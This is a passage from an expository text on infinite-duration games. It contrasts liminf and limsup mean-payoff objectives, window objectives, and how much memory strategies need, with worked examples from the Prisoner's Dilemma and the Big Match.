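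The coNP-hardness proof does not apply directly to a group of players in an alternating-move game, because the graph it builds from a formula does not come from a payoff table.

### Conditions joined by "or"

So far the controller has had to meet every goal on a list. A designer may also want a conditional goal, such as "if users send at most five requests a second on average, keep the average delay under two seconds". This is an "or" statement, which holds if users average more than five requests a second or the average delay is under two seconds.

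Velner later proved, in *Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games are Undecidable* (2014), that no algorithm can decide in all cases whether the controller can enforce such conditions. The conditions compare long-run averages with numbers, using ≤, <, ≥ or >, and can combine these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". If an average does not converge, the conditions use its liminf.

This language contains both liminf and limsup goals, because a liminf of at most 0 is the same as a limsup of at least 0 for the negated weights. If the only comparisons are ≥ and ≤, joining goals of both kinds with "and" gives the mixed problem above, which is coNP-complete and therefore decidable. The undecidability must therefore come from "or", strict comparisons, or both.

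### Averages over a window

Chatterjee and colleagues propose a different kind of goal, the window objective, which avoids limits over the whole play. A window objective of length l is met if, after some round, the average counted from any later starting round reaches 0 or more within l rounds.

A window objective is stricter than liminf. If the controller meets it, the late part of the play can be divided into consecutive stretches of at most l rounds, each with a total of at least 0. The running total then never falls by more than a fixed amount, so the liminf is at least 0. The window also limits how long a bad stretch can last, which liminf does not. For example, a server that handles two types of request can meet a liminf goal while neglecting each type for longer and longer periods, but a window forces it to restore the balance regularly.

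In the two-loop example, the controller that takes each loop 99 times repeats a cycle of 200 rounds, so it secures (0.99, 0.99) with a window of 200. The plan that secures (1, 1) under liminf fails for every window length l, because its visits to each vertex eventually last longer than l rounds.

With one coordinate, an algorithm can decide whether the controller can meet a window objective. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the graph, the number of digits in the weights, and l. When Chatterjee and colleagues published this result, no polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games was known, so window objectives offered a faster substitute. Window objectives no longer have that theoretical advantage, but their algorithm is simple, and the limit on bad stretches is useful in itself.

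One can also ask whether the controller can win for some window length, without fixing the length. With one coordinate, this problem is in NP ∩ coNP, and any algorithm for it can also be used to solve mean-payoff games. If some length works in a graph with n vertices and weights up to W, then (n − 1)(nW + 1) works too, which is 459 for n = 10 and W = 5.

A controller that can guarantee an average above 0 can always meet a window objective, but a guarantee of exactly 0 may not be enough. Suppose an edge worth −1 leads to a vertex where the opponent can wait on a loop worth 0 for as long as it likes before taking an edge worth +1 back to the start. The running total is always −1 or 0, so the average tends to 0. But if the opponent waits longer on each visit, the −1 takes longer and longer to offset, so no window length works.

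With several coordinates, windows make the problem harder instead of easier. For a fixed window length, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, even with two coordinates if the weights can be large. If the length is not fixed, every algorithm takes more steps on some inputs than a tower of exponentials 2^(2^(2^…)) whose height grows with the input.

Replacing averages with running totals does not make the problem easier either. A goal for totals might, for example, require the liminf of each running total to be at least 0. Deciding whether the controller can meet such a goal is in NP ∩ coNP when there is one coordinate, but Chatterjee and colleagues prove that it is undecidable when there are several, for both liminf and limsup goals.

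## How much memory the difference needs

Controllers with finite memory do equally well under liminf and limsup, and so do players with finite memory in a repeated game. The two rules can therefore give different payoffs only if someone keeps track of an ever longer history, though this often takes very little memory.

### When every player has finite memory

If every player's strategy is a deterministic machine with finitely many states, play eventually repeats a cycle, so the average payoff converges and its liminf equals its limsup. If the machines also randomise, together they form a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. The average payoff still converges with probability 1, but its limit may differ from one play to the next.

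The best payoff from deviating is also the same under both rules, even if the deviator has unlimited memory. The other players' machines have finitely many combinations of states, so the deviator is in effect moving around a finite graph, and the argument about cycles in mean-payoff games applies. If μ is the highest average payoff of any cycle that the deviator can reach, no deviation has a limsup above μ, and repeating the best cycle forever gives a liminf of μ. So a combination of deterministic finite-memory strategies is an equilibrium under limsup exactly when it is one under liminf.

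In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs of two finite machines never sum to more than 6, however large the machines are. Finite machines therefore cannot achieve, or even approximate, the limsup equilibrium that gives each player 5.

Under liminf, a controller loses much less by having only finite memory. According to *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, if a controller with unlimited memory can keep several liminf averages at their thresholds, one with finite memory can keep them all within any chosen margin of those thresholds.

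*Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) has an example of the larger gap. A controller chooses in each round between two loops, worth (9, 1) and (1, 9), and wants the larger of the two liminf averages to be as low as possible. With finite memory both averages converge, and they sum to 10, so the larger is at least 5. With unlimited memory, the controller can repeat (1, 9) until the first average falls to 2, then (9, 1) until the second falls to 2, and so on. Each stretch must be about six times as long as all the play before it. Both liminf averages are then at most 2, and longer stretches bring them down to 1. Minimising a liminf is the same as maximising the limsup of the negated payoffs, so the controller gains for the same reason as the players in the limsup schedule.

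### What the limsup schedule costs

In the schedule with blocks of i! rounds, at least one player must keep track of when each block ends. Both players repeat the same actions during a block, so a deterministic machine receives the same input in every round. If it returned to an earlier state during the block, it would keep cycling and never change its action. To end a block of L rounds, the machine must therefore pass through about L different states. A block that ends at round T makes up almost all of the rounds played so far, so the machine needs about log₂ T bits of memory by then.

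Only one player has to count. If Row follows the schedule, Column can always play the opposite of Row's last action, which takes one bit of memory. Column then defects while Row cooperates and cooperates while Row defects, except for one round at each switch. Both players still get a limsup payoff of 5, the highest possible, so this is also an equilibrium.

Row can save almost all of the memory by randomising. Row stores only the block number i and, instead of counting rounds, ends the block with probability 1/i! in each round. By round i!/√i, the probability that block i has already ended is at most 1/√i, and the earlier blocks take up, in expectation, at most 2/√i of the rounds so far. The expected average of the player whom block i favours is therefore at least about 5(1 − 3/√i), which tends to 5. Each player's limsup is 5 whether one takes the expectation before or after the limsup.

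| Rounds played | Bits to count every round | Bits to store the block number (typical) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 20 | 4 |
| 10^12 | 40 | 4 |
| 10^100 | 333 | 7 |

If the blocks grow faster than i!, the block number grows even more slowly. The memory can therefore grow as slowly as Row likes, but it must keep growing, because a finite machine makes the averages converge. The slower growth requires Row to use events of ever smaller probability.

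With a shared clock that shows the round number, players would need no memory to follow the schedule, because it is a fixed rule that assigns actions to rounds. The liminf and limsup payoffs can therefore differ even when no player remembers anything.

A clock can also replace unlimited memory when the average converges. *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2014) describes a version of Matching Pennies in which Row gets 1 for matching on heads and 0 for a mismatch, while a match on tails gives Row 1 in every round from then on. Row can secure an average of at least 1 − ε by playing tails with probability ε in every round. Securing exactly 1 requires infinite memory or a clock. With a clock, Row plays tails with probability 1/2^j for 2^(j²) rounds, then moves to j + 1.

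### The Big Match

In the schedule, memory buys a higher payoff for both players. In a zero-sum game, it can decide whether a player secures anything at all. The standard example is the Big Match, where Row tries to predict Column's choices. These are Row's payoffs:

| | Column chooses 0 | Column chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row predicts 0** | 1, and play continues | 0, and play continues |
| **Row predicts 1** | 0 in this and every later round | 1 in this and every later round |

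Column can hold Row to 1/2 without any memory by tossing a fair coin each round. If Row knows the length of the game, Row can secure 1/2 by predicting 1 with probability 1/(k + 1) when k rounds are left. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman give this rule in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*.

- If Column chooses 0, Row expects (k/(k + 1)) × (1 + (k − 1)/2) = k/2.
- If Column chooses 1, Row expects k/(k + 1) + (k/(k + 1)) × (k − 1)/2 = k/2.

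If nobody knows when the game will end, remembering only the round number does not help Row. Suppose Row's probability of predicting 1 depends only on the round number. Then for any ε > 0 there is a round N such that the chance of Row first predicting 1 in round N or later is below ε. Column chooses 0 before round N and 1 from then on. If Row predicts 1 before round N, Row gets 0 forever. Otherwise Row gets 0 in every round from N on, except with a probability below ε. Row's long-run average is therefore at most ε under either rule.

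A fixed amount of memory without a clock is just as useless, even if Row updates it at random. For a long time, Column chooses 1 with a small probability ε each round and 0 otherwise. From any memory state, either Row can never predict 1 again, whatever Column does, or Row has a fixed positive chance of predicting 1 within the next few rounds. After enough rounds, Row has almost certainly either predicted 1, most likely wrongly, or reached a state from which it will always predict 0. Column then chooses 1 forever, and Row gets almost nothing.

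David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy in 1968 that does work. It relies on a counter d, the number of times that Column has chosen 0 minus the number of times that Column has chosen 1. In Elon Kohlberg's version, Row predicts 1 with probability ξ²(1 − ξ)^d if d is positive and ξ² otherwise, for some small ξ. There are two cases:

- Suppose Row never predicts 1. If Row's liminf were below 1/2, d would be negative in infinitely many rounds, and Row would predict 1 in one of them with probability 1. The liminf is therefore almost certainly at least 1/2.
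- Suppose Row does predict 1. The prediction is wrong if d is about to rise and right if d is about to fall. Rises and falls between any two neighbouring levels alternate, and the probabilities of predicting 1 on a rise and on the next fall differ only by a factor of 1 − ξ. Adding them up shows that P(wrong) ≤ ξ + P(right)/(1 − ξ), so the prediction costs Row very little on balance.

Row therefore secures about 1/2 − ξ. After T rounds the counter can be anywhere between −T and T, so storing it takes roughly log₂ T bits, about as many as counting the rounds does.

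### Less memory for limsup than for liminf

The Big Match has the same value under liminf and limsup. This follows from Mertens and Neyman's theorem, and Kohlberg had already proved it for all games with a single state that play can leave. But a strategy that secures Row nearly that value under limsup may secure much less under liminf, and it may need less memory than one that does so under liminf.

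Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký proved in *The Big Match in Small Space* (2016) that a strategy can secure nearly 1/2 in the Big Match under liminf while using, with probability close to 1, only on the order of log log T bits of memory by round T. They also proved that under limsup the memory can grow as slowly as one likes, as it can in the randomised schedule.

Both strategies use sampling. Under liminf, Row divides the game into epochs, with epoch i lasting about 2^i rounds, and splits epoch i into i parts. In each part, Row runs a counter strategy on i² randomly sampled rounds and predicts 0 in all the others. In epoch 20, which lasts about a million rounds, Row samples 8,000. Row provably uses at most 4i⁶ memory states by the end of epoch i. For epoch 100, which ends after about 10^30 rounds, this bound is 42 bits, while a full counter would take 102. Over fewer than about two billion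 rounds, a full counter takes less memory than this bound.

To use even less memory, Row has to make the epochs grow faster, and then Row's liminf and limsup payoffs can differ widely. In each part of epoch i, Row's counter strategy tolerates about i bad samples out of i² before it predicts 1 with its full probability. If the epochs only double in length, the rounds that these samples represent are a tiny share of the game so far. If the epochs grow much faster, those rounds can outnumber all the rounds before them. Column can then choose 1 until Row's average is close to 0, and choose 0 later in the same part to make up for it. Row's limsup remains at least about 1/2, but the liminf can be close to 0.

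The 2016 paper left open whether every strategy with so little memory fails under liminf. The gap is therefore between the best known strategies, and nobody has shown that liminf requires more memory in the Big Match.

It also disappears if Row has a clock. According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, a clock and finite memory together secure nothing in the Big Match, but the theorem covers only strategies that update their memory deterministically. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman later proved that with random updates, a clock and one bit of memory are enough to secure nearly the value. Their strategy works under liminf, and therefore under limsup, and in all long enough finite games. It divides the game into epochs whose lengths shrink toward zero as a share of the game so far, and uses the bit to test whether Column's choices in the current epoch have been bad for Row.

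Row has to hide that bit from Column. In 2025, Hansen and colleagues proved that if Column can see Row's memory, Row cannot secure more than 0 in long games with any fixed number of memory states, even with a clock. They also found strategies for every finite zero-sum stochastic game that work when the opponent can see the memory. With high probability, these strategies use on the order of log n memory states in the first n rounds, which again takes about log log n bits. Row plays as if future payoffs were discounted at a fixed rate, and adjusts the rate with a counter that moves only occasionally and at random. These strategies come close to the value in all long enough finite games. It is not known whether strategies with so little visible memory can also come close to the value under liminf, or how little visible memory is enough under limsup.

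The evidence that liminf needs more memory is stronger for games with infinitely many positions. *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) studies deterministic games on infinite graphs in which each position has finitely many moves. For several limsup goals about averages and running totals, a clock and at most one extra bit of memory are enough to win. For certain liminf goals about running totals, no finite amount of memory is enough, even with a clock.

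*Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (2021) proves a similar result for a single player who faces chance and wants the liminf of the running average to be at least 0. Chance repeatedly picks one of several options, and the player must later copy the choice or lose. The number of options slowly grows without limit, so any finite memory eventually becomes too small, even for near-optimal play with a clock.

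### Opponents that no program can answer

Against a deterministic finite machine, a player's best response is to repeat the best cycle, which another finite machine can do. A computer program with unlimited memory can be a harder opponent. In *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) ask in which two-player games a program can play a strategy that has best responses, none of which a program can carry out. They define a player's payoff as the liminf of the running average, which exists even if the average never settles.

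The condition is that some player with a choice of actions can earn more than their punishment value when the punisher is not allowed to randomise. Rock-Paper-Scissors fails it because a player who can predict the opponent's action can always win the round, so the punishment value is the maximum payoff. In a game that fails the condition, the best response to a program is to compute its next action and choose the best reply. Vicki Knoblauch had already shown that the Prisoner's Dilemma meets the condition.

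The proof uses two sets of programs: those that halt and output 0 when given their own number as input, and those that halt with any other output. No algorithm can separate the two sets. In a simple version, Column's program usually lets Row have the maximum payoff, but at increasingly rare dates Row must choose between two actions to indicate which set the next program belongs to. Column keeps running all these programs in the background and punishes Row forever if one of them halts and shows that Row's answer was wrong.

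Row can get the maximum by answering every question correctly, so a best response exists. But no program can answer every question correctly, because it would then separate the two sets, which is impossible. Every computable strategy therefore earns at most the punishment value. Permanent punishment lowers the limsup as well as the liminf, so this argument works under both rules. Dargaj and Simonsen also characterise the games in which such strategies can form an equilibrium.

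### Is the choice only an artefact of infinity?

The choice between liminf and limsup can matter even if the game does not last forever. Suppose two firms set prices once a day in a Prisoner's Dilemma and follow the schedule with blocks of i! days. The first seven blocks take 16 years. Row then gets nothing for the next 110 years, so it matters little to Row that its average will eventually return to nearly 5.

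Finite machines make the two rules agree because their play eventually cycles, but the cycle may begin only after any realistic game has ended. A player can run the schedule for a million rounds with 20 bits of memory, or typically with 4 bits and a source of randomness. A machine with a 64-bit counter does not have to repeat itself for 2^64 rounds, which is about 585 billion years at one round a second. Assuming finite memory therefore does not remove the idealisation, because the agreement still depends on an infinite horizon.

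The payoffs of 5 each are an artefact in the sense that the two players' averages never sum to more than 6 at any date. But the difference between keeping an average up and regaining it matters in finite games too. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký suggest that liminf suits a game of unknown but large length, in which a player wants a good average whenever the game stops, while limsup describes the ability to recover from any losing streak. In the Big Match, their strategy with the slowest-growing memory lets a player recover from every losing streak, but the player's average may be close to 0 if the game stops during one. Their liminf strategy avoids this with a few dozen bits of memory, even over 10^30 rounds.
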